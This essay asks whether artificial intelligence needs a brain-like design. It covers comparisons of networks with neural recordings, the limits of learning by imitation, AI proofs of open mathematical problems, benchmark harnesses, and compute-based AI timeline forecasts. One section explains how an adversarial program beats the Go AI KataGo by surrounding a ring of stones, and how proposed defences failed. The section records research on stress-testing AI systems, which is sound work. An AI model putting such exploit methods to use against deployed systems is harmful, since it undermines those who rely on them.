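Today's AI systems allow a more direct test of premise 4. If they differ from brains in ways that matter and still match or beat people at hard mental work, then that work, at least, doesn't require a brain-like design.

Like a brain, a large language model has many simple units and learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This method, backpropagation, gives every weight its own exact correction. In a brain, by contrast, a connection between two neurons seems to change mostly according to the activity of those two cells, along with chemical signals such as dopamine that reach many cells at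 once. Some neuroscientists think the cortex might approximate backpropagation, but nobody has shown that it does.

A brain also learns while it works, whereas a model normally does its learning before anyone uses it. A language model has no body, so it can't learn about cups by dropping them, as a toddler does. It learns mostly from text, although developers now train many models on pictures and sound as well.

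It is hard to tell from such a list how much the differences matter, because two systems with different parts may do much the same calculation. Neuroscientists can check whether they do.

### Better at naming objects, worse at predicting neurons

Researchers can measure how brain-like a neural network is by showing the same images to the network and to a monkey. They record neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps it recognise objects. They use some of the images to fit a formula that predicts each neuron's activity from the activity of the network's units, then test the formula on the remaining images. A network counts as more brain-like if its formula predicts the neurons' responses to those images more accurately.

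*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reported that the best networks of the time represented objects about as well as the monkey's cortex did. Their layered design came partly from early models of the visual cortex, but engineers had trained them only to name what was in a photograph, and much of the resemblance was therefore unintended. For some years, networks that named objects more accurately were also better at predicting how neurons in the cortex responded.

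Later networks reversed the trend. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 135 networks predicted the activity of 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw 14 photographs many times, in different positions, so that the researchers could map which parts of a picture excited a neuron. The networks that did best on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, generally predicted the neurons' activity less well. A network that named 84.9 percent of the ImageNet photographs correctly predicted it no better than one that named 74.3 percent.

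In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) put the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. They also compared several hundred networks with five people who had worked through most of the test photographs. 111 networks did about as well as the people, and four did better. One of those four, from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a 2019 network.

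Accurate networks seem to use different clues from people to recognise objects. The researchers asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, then compared the marks with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The most accurate networks often relied on background textures, and some used watermarks.

In the 2023 experiment, Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with a penalty for relying on parts of the picture that people hadn't marked. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others. The mismatch therefore came more from the training than from the design, and engineers can reduce it, though they didn't need to do so to reach human accuracy.

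The results support premise 4 for this one skill, but they are weaker evidence about sight in general. A network that recognises a trout by the hands holding it up will do well on holiday photographs but badly on pictures of trout in a river. Some of the superhuman accuracy may therefore come from relying on cues that are common in the test images.

### Language models and listeners

Studies of language use a similar method, except that people listen to stories in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain. Models trained only on text can predict a surprising amount of this activity. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models and found that their similarity to brain signals rose with size, the amount of training text, and with further training to behave as people want.

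Some of that rise may be an artefact, because a larger model gives the formula more numbers to draw on, which can improve the predictions even if the model has learned nothing useful. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size. The benefit of scale then shrank or even reversed.

Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used brain recordings from nine people listening to radio stories. Models with 3 billion weights predicted brain activity as well as models with 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. The team also compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. This made the models worse at handling grammar and the connections between sentences, but most compression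 methods hardly changed how well the models predicted brain activity. A model can apparently lose some skill with language without becoming less like a brain by this measure, although with nine listeners the study could have missed small effects.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to become worse at predicting brain activity, and they did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept this ability. This could mean that models need to handle language as brains do. But brain activity reflects the grammar and meaning of what people hear, so a model can hardly lose its ability to predict that activity without also losing some information about the words, which could explain the worse results.

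The order in which models acquire these abilities suggests some convergence too. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) cites earlier work in which models first came to predict brain activity, then learned to form correct sentences, and later learned to use language for other tasks. Its own experiments found that models at first predict activity in the left and right hemispheres about equally well, but the quality of the two predictions diverges at roughly the time the model learns grammar. In most people, the left hemisphere handles most language processing.

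One explanation for this likeness is that good learners find the same patterns in the same language, whatever they are made of. A machine could then come to represent words much as a brain does without anyone copying one. If this is right, the likeness gives engineers no reason to start from the brain.

### Learning from what people wrote

Language models imitate human writing rather than the brain itself. A sceptic could therefore say that engineers have copied human intelligence instead of finding another way to produce it. This is a serious objection to premise 3, because a machine that imitates people might never surpass them. It isn't an objection to premise 4, which concerns how a machine is built. Children also learn most of what they know from other people.

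The argument for a cap on models' abilities is that training rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever a person wrote next, including mistakes. For example, a model that perfectly predicted club players' chess moves would play like a club player.

A model that imitates people can still become a little better than they are. Suppose ten weak chess players each find the right move 70 percent of the time and otherwise blunder in different ways. A model that has learned from all ten and always picks the most popular move will rarely blunder. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it could play at about 1,500, the level of a good club player but far below a grandmaster. The method can't correct a mistake that all the players make.

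In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without imitating human players. It started with only the rules and played against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations. After each game, a training program adjusted its neural network to favour the moves the search had rated highest and to predict the winner better, which made the next search stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compares it with a network of the same design trained on strong players' games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess the same way and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours.

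Learning from human games did hold a program back in Go. But Go has a rule that decides who won, and AlphaZero could quickly play millions of games without people. Most mental work has no such rule and can't be practiced so quickly without people.

Developers now use similar trial and error to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model might make 16 attempts at a mathematics problem and get two right. The training program then makes the steps in those two more likely and the steps in the other 14 less likely. Developers don't have to show the model how to solve the problems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised an experimental model's score on a competition for American school students from 15.6 to 71 percent.

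If all 16 attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so it needs some ability to begin with. Human text normally supplies that ability, but it isn't always necessary. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest in abstract puzzles, describes competitive networks with only 7 million weights and no earlier training on text or anything else. Those networks can do only the puzzles, and developers still start with human text to build models with wide-ranging ability.

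### Problems nobody had solved

If human text limited what models could do, they shouldn't be able to solve problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve. Mathematics is the best place to test this, because a proof is either valid or invalid.

AI systems have improved quickly at mathematics. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls a test from about 2021 on which an OpenAI model scored 55 percent and children aged nine to 12 scored 60. FrontierMath, a set of problems from Epoch AI, is much harder. The best model solved about 5 percent of its hardest section, Tier 4, when Epoch released that section in July 2025. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98 percent in September 2026.

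The Tier 4 problems already had known answers. Epoch AI built a harder test from the hundreds of unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left when he died in 1996. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, picked 68 that he considered both difficult and important. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of compute and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

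Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. Four other leading models solved none. In further attempts with more money and different setups, Astra solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 because most failed.

People had solved none of these problems when Bloom chose them, so a score of 3 percent is better than it looks beside 98. The rule about Lean also makes the test harder than ordinary research. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long in English and 1.2 million lines long in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because somebody also had to translate a deep earlier result.

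By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions were among more than 700 proofs by an unreleased model that OpenAI had published that month. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of those 372, or about 6 percent of the problems the model tried, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 each.

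According to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years. A simpler agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean also solved all nine, though it cost more to run on the hardest ones.

Such claims need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that others had already published (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The same article notes that the proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its October proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the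 Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen, who led the team that found the mismatch, thinks the code probably does solve the problem.

The most striking case came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians have confirmed its steps with several proof-checkers. A person worked on it throughout, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had also drafted a 900-page proof, which others are still reading.

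djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, concludes that leading AI systems are now superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. Even if a fair number of the October proofs turn out to be wrong, that seems right as a statement about this one task. No mathematician has ever settled a couple of hundred open problems across so many fields in so short a time. It is also strong evidence against the idea that learning from human text caps a model at the human level.

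But mathematicians also have to come up with questions. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience argues that current models wouldn't have come up with the ones behind compressed sensing, which made hospital MRI scans much faster. Trial and error works well on proofs because a computer can check them. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that could prove the hardest theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

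### How many words does it take?

People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by age 20, and a keen reader might double that. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many as the child heard.

The comparison is unfair to the model in some ways. Its training text covers law, medicine and dozens of languages, and no 20-year-old knows more than a small fraction of that. Learning grammar takes much less text. The models in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* learned it after around 10 billion tokens, which by the same estimate is about 270 times what a five-year-old has heard. In the BabyLM challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100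 million words, and the best entries do well at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Children also see, touch and hear much besides words, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. Sight can't be the whole explanation, because blind children learn to speak well too. So the gap is real, but nobody can quantify it fairly.

Today's AI systems need far more examples than people do, but this is weak evidence against the claim that machines can exceed people, because a company can buy a great deal of text and needs to train a model only once. It is a more serious problem for present methods in fields where experience is scarce. Nobody has a trillion examples of how to found a company or end a war, so a learner that needs thousands of examples where a person needs three will do badly there. Byrnes's view that machines will need a learning method like the brain's is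 strongest in these fields.

### Games without instructions

A model that needed an enormous amount of text to train may still learn new things quickly afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each control does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model scores higher by solving levels in fewer actions.

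Astra's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features. The model keeps its earlier private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI also lets users set how much reasoning the model does:

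| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7 percent.

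The improvement isn't all due to the harness, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of memory in July. Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. But its overall score was still only 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an objection that rival developers can't use the software behind the 99.9 percent result. The objection is a good reason to compare companies' models on the Standard harness. It matters less when comparing a model with people, because human players keep their memory between moves.

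With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 52 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could solve the games. The measure doesn't include cost, and people still cost much less. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000 in total, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game.

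The result weakens the idea that machines can learn only from huge numbers of examples. It doesn't show that Astra is superhuman at learning, because the human baseline comes from ordinary volunteers rather than the best players. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Learning on the job

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses. At maximum effort, better memory alone raised its score by 36 points, so much of what looks like a lack of intelligence in a model may be a lack of memory.

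The same problem occurs outside tests, over longer periods than a game. After six months in a job, a person has learned which customers exaggerate and which old reports to distrust, usually without writing it down. A deployed model normally still has the weights it had on its first day. It can keep notes and search them later. These work well for facts but less well for skills, which people also find hard to pass on in writing.

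A network can in principle learn as it works. In 2024, entrants in ARC Prize's contest on an earlier set of puzzles briefly retrained their networks on the few examples in each puzzle before answering it, and the best score rose to 53.5 percent. This is harder to do in a product, because new training can overwrite old skills and the company would have to repeat its safety tests whenever the model's weights changed. For now, most developers rely on longer memories and frequent new models.

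This is a serious gap for anyone who expects today's systems to replace experienced staff. But it is weak evidence that premise 4 is false, because it results largely from how companies choose to run their models. If engineers close the gap, copies of a model could pool what they learn at work, as they already can in training.

### Losing at Go to a bad player

KataGo, a program that learned mostly by playing itself, is far better at Go than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. The second program doesn't play Go well, but it wins by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to escape. Kellin Pelrine,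 an amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo without a computer's help.

Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried several defences, including training KataGo on positions of this kind and replacing its network with a transformer. New adversaries beat every defence, mostly with variations on the same ring. More practice therefore does not easily remove the weakness, at least with the methods they tried.

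A decent human player would probably learn to spot the ring after losing to it once or twice. KataGo can't learn from its losses this way because its weights stay fixed between games. It is superhuman against opponents who play in the usual way, but well below human level against someone who knows about the ring. This matters a great deal in work such as catching fraud or defending computers, where opponents look for such weaknesses.

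It is less clear that a brain-like design would help. People have blind spots too, as optical illusions and confidence tricks show. Wang and his colleagues could search for KataGo's weaknesses because the program never changed and could keep playing indefinitely. Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, so we don't know how many such weaknesses a champion has.

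## Can the brain's computing power tell us when machines will match people?

Forecasters can use the brain to estimate how much computing a machine will need to match people, even if they think the machine needn't work like a brain. The brain has a limited number of cells that fire at a limited rate, so forecasters can estimate how much computing it does. They can then extend the trend in the price of computing to predict the year when a machine with that much computing power becomes affordable. This method was attractive because it doesn't require understanding intelligence, but that is also the main reason to doubt the dates it produces.

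### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina reports on edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina took

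100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, one-thirtieth of his figure for a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took their nearly equal play as support for his estimate. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that share. If Deep Blue had been ten times slower, one three-hundredth might have sounded plausible too.

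He then asked when such a computer would cost about $1,000, since he thought it made no economic sense to build an artificial person who cost more than a real one. Computer performance was doubling every year in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions a second before 2030. That same year, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

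The hardware half of Moravec's forecast was about right, but the hardware alone was not enough to produce a machine that matches a person. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a $2,000 graphics card for home computers that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, and $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025 money. An instruction and a FLOP aren't quite the same thing, but they are close enough for this comparison.

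Moravec expected the software to follow because of his experience with robot vision, where a million instructions a second was enough to track a white line and 100 million was enough to follow a road. He explained AI's slow start by pointing out that researchers moved to ever cheaper machines as computers improved, so a typical AI program had only about a million instructions a second available from 1960 to 1990. Even so, he expected machines to need about another half century, until the late 2040s, to master the hardest human skills, such as social interaction.

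The method seems to tolerate large errors. If computing power doubles at a steady rate, a mistake about the brain moves the date by

doubling time × log2(size of the mistake).

If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in estimating how much is needed shifts the predicted date by only 3.3 years, and a thousandfold error shifts it by ten. But the formula leaves out any time people need to work out how to use that power.

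### How much computing does a brain do?

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to make the most careful estimate, which he did for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough for a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer.

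He gives most weight to counting signals between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He thinks each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. A simple model of one signal's effect takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated. That gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

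Modelling what makes each neuron fire gives the same range. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons. He guesses that learning also fits within the range, though it is one of the larger uncertainties. He also guesses that the brain's other ways of signalling, many of which are slower or less precise, don't add much.

His other methods serve mainly as checks on this range. One scales up from a part of the brain that programs can imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. The retina does much more than detect edges. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output are 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, and 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his range is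 too low, because the networks may use far more computing than the job requires.

Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. A network that recognises ten images a second uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. If matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and the task uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain would run at between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these inputs "very made-up", so the agreement with his main range is weak evidence for it.

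A different check uses the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. Under this limit, an idealised computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as a strict ceiling, because in theory a computer can do almost all of its work without erasing anything.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Even the range from counting signals alone, 10^13 to 10^17, spans a factor of 10,000. By Moravec's reasoning, with computing power doubling every year, that range means about 13 years of uncertainty in the date, on top of any uncertainty about software.

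### A lifetime of computing

A chip that can run an intelligent program is of little use until somebody has trained one. The simplest way to include training is to count the computing a brain does while its owner grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, which is about 32 years, this comes to

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith's range for the brain makes it anything from 10^22 to 10^26.

Developers have passed all of these marks. Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, roughly 20 times the central figure. It estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly 500 times the central figure and five times the top of the range.

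There was no sudden change when training compute reached 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with this much compute could write programs and answer hard questions about law and science, which few people in 1998 expected from a computer with no body. But they couldn't take over a job and get better at it over months, as a new employee does. Comparing computers with the brain therefore predicted roughly when machines would start to do a lot of educated work, though that may have been luck, and was wrong if it was meant to predict general intelligence at 10^24 FLOP.

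Similar totals of computation can also come from very different ways of learning. A model the size of Chinchilla, generating 50 tokens a second, uses about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is below the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain and about 140 times less than his central estimate. Large models reach their huge training totals by processing far more text than any person could read, whereas a child learns from little data with a brain that does a great deal of computing per second.

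### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), also at Open Philanthropy, used Carlsmith's work to build the best-known forecast of this kind. She asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. Since nobody knew how much compute that would take, she spread her bets over several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives these medians and weights:

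| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network that runs on as much computing as a brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
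| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

The last 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Cotra set her lifetime anchor at 10,000 times the simple product above, partly because human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied a good chance that a model trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, a program that played a video game, would be transformative, and AlphaStar clearly wasn't.

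Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors, which multiply three quantities: the computing a brain-sized network does per second of experience, the number of examples it needs, and the seconds of experience in each example. She called the last of these the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It might be the length of a sentence for a yes-or-no question about that sentence, or years for running a company. She considered values from one second to a billion seconds, and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty.

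The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search for a working brain. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one did about as much computing as a tiny worm. At 5,000 FLOP/s each for 600 million years, the total is about 10^41 FLOP, or 200 trillion times the estimate for Grok 4.

She then estimated when each amount would become affordable. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three years, and that spending would grow until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She put the chance that a transformative model would be affordable at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100.

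In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. She had decided that automating most AI research would be enough for AI to transform the world, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. This made the shorter horizons more plausible, since programmers find out quickly whether code works. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Later, she put her median for a less demanding milestone at 2031 or 2032.

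Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces most of the original error to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update, assumed that computing power and better algorithms would together improve AI training 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data put the true figure at 10.7-fold. The forecasts were fairly close on spending and prices, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, when the real gain was about 200 percent. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition for this input, and had written that she'd spent less time on it than on any other.

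A hundred-billion-fold increase, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor, takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 11 years at 10.7-fold. The choice of anchor mattered much less than the growth rate. Alexander reports that the model's dates barely change if we keep only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that the new date matches what many people in the field now expect. That agreement isn't a test of the model, though, because those people have seen the same data.

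### Does the brain's figure fix any date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this approach was mistaken. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that intelligent machines will arrive once computers can be supplied with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so knowing when computers will reach the brain's FLOP/s doesn't tell us when they will match people.

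He thinks the date depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. The graphs show only how much compute people have. The compute needed falls as knowledge improves, and biology can't be used to estimate how fast.

Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better methods only halve the compute required every two to three years, then programmers using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of a decade later, with about 8 to 16 times as much compute. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were just learning how to train networks with many layers. Alexander's account confirms that he was right to single out this assumption. But Yudkowsky also expected new methods whose gains would not fit any steady rate of improvement, and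 Alexander thinks none has appeared.

The comparison with watts is a little unfair, since the scaling laws relate a language model's error to its training compute, not its electricity use. Still, those laws describe neural networks, and the amount of computing a brain does has no special place in them.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but argued, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that it is useful for setting limits on the date. Training one giant model by trial and error is a wasteful way to build a mind, so if even that becomes affordable by some year, people will probably have found a cheaper way before then. On this view, the evolution anchor is a rough upper limit, since a blind search of about that size has already produced people.

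But 10^41 FLOP may not be enough to repeat that search. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the anchor leaves out the compute needed to simulate a world detailed enough for intelligence to evolve in. Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth partly by luck. Intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where it evolved, even if it failed to evolve on many others.

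Even if the limit is sound, it is too high to constrain the date much. If training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, it would take about 22 years to rise from Grok 4's level to 10^41 FLOP. If prices kept falling at their current rate, a training run of that size would then cost more than 100 billion times as much as Grok 4's, which no economy could pay for. The lower anchors give tighter limits, but only for someone who already believes that a brain-scale network would be enough.

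### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

Yudkowsky was confident that people could build a mind as capable as a human's that does less computing than a brain. One of his reasons is that computers can take far more steps in a row than neurons can. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't generally true. Another is that neurons spend a lot of energy pumping charged atoms in and out after each signal. He estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows at its temperature.

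Jacob Cannell (2022) argued in *Brain Efficiency* that Landauer's limit is the wrong limit to compare the brain with. It is the energy needed to erase a bit very slowly and with a high risk of error. Switching a bit quickly and reliably takes perhaps 50 times as much. A synapse also does something closer to a small multiplication than a single bit flip, and an ordinary chip needs a great many bit operations to multiply. Both brains and chips use most of their energy to move signals along wires. When Cannell added up these energy requirements, he found that the brain performs close to the best that any conventional computer of its size and power could.

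Critics replied that no law of nature fixes the energy that wiring needs. An optical fibre many kilometres long uses far less energy per metre to carry a bit than a wire on a chip does. Cannell can answer that the devices at each end of the fibre are too large and power-hungry to connect neighbouring neurons. That is a good argument that the brain is well engineered for its tight constraints, but a much weaker one about what machines can do with more room. He also set aside computers that avoid erasing bits, because nobody has built a practical one.

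Neither side has clearly won, partly because they measure different things. Cannell may be right that the brain wastes little energy per operation, but it could still use far more operations than a task needs. If a person takes a minute to multiply two five-digit numbers, their brain uses about 1,200 joules, while a chip uses less than a billionth of a joule. Savings that large may not be possible for thinking about ethics or chemistry, but an argument about the physics of wires can't rule them out.

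This dispute matters less than its length suggests, because a machine can exceed a brain without being as efficient. Our ancestors' food supply limited the brain's power use, but a single data centre can draw as much power as tens of millions of brains. Cannell himself estimated that if people knew how the brain worked, about 1,000 brain-like agents could run on about 1,000 graphics chips, using a kilowatt or less each. A kilowatt is 50 times the power of a brain, but at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs $2.40 a day, which few employers would consider too much for a capable researcher. If Cannell is right, the brain's efficiency limits how cheap artificial thinking can eventually get, but not how capable it can be.

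### What forecasters use now

Most forecasters now start from what machines can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, uses METR's time horizons to judge predictions she made on 14 January. Within about two months, her forecasts for software engineering seemed much too conservative to her. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses AI companies' revenue, METR's graph, AI's part in building AI, and how badly AI still runs a business.

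The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, partly because METR had revised its tests and measured new models. Neither change would have affected a forecast based on the number of synapses in the brain. Forecasters who use METR's results discover their mistakes much sooner, but the weaknesses of METR's tasks carry over to their forecasts.

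These forecasts still use compute. The AI Futures Project uses time horizons to estimate how much compute, adjusted for better algorithms, a system would need to replace the engineers. Like Cotra, it assumes a growing supply of compute, but it extrapolates from existing models instead of using her anchors. The group also has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. Alexander reports that it guesses AI would need a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months to seriously speed up its own development. If horizons double every three and a half months, requiring three months instead of three weeks delays the forecast by only about seven months. However, he warns that the horizon AI needs in real work might correspond to a completely different number on METR's chart.
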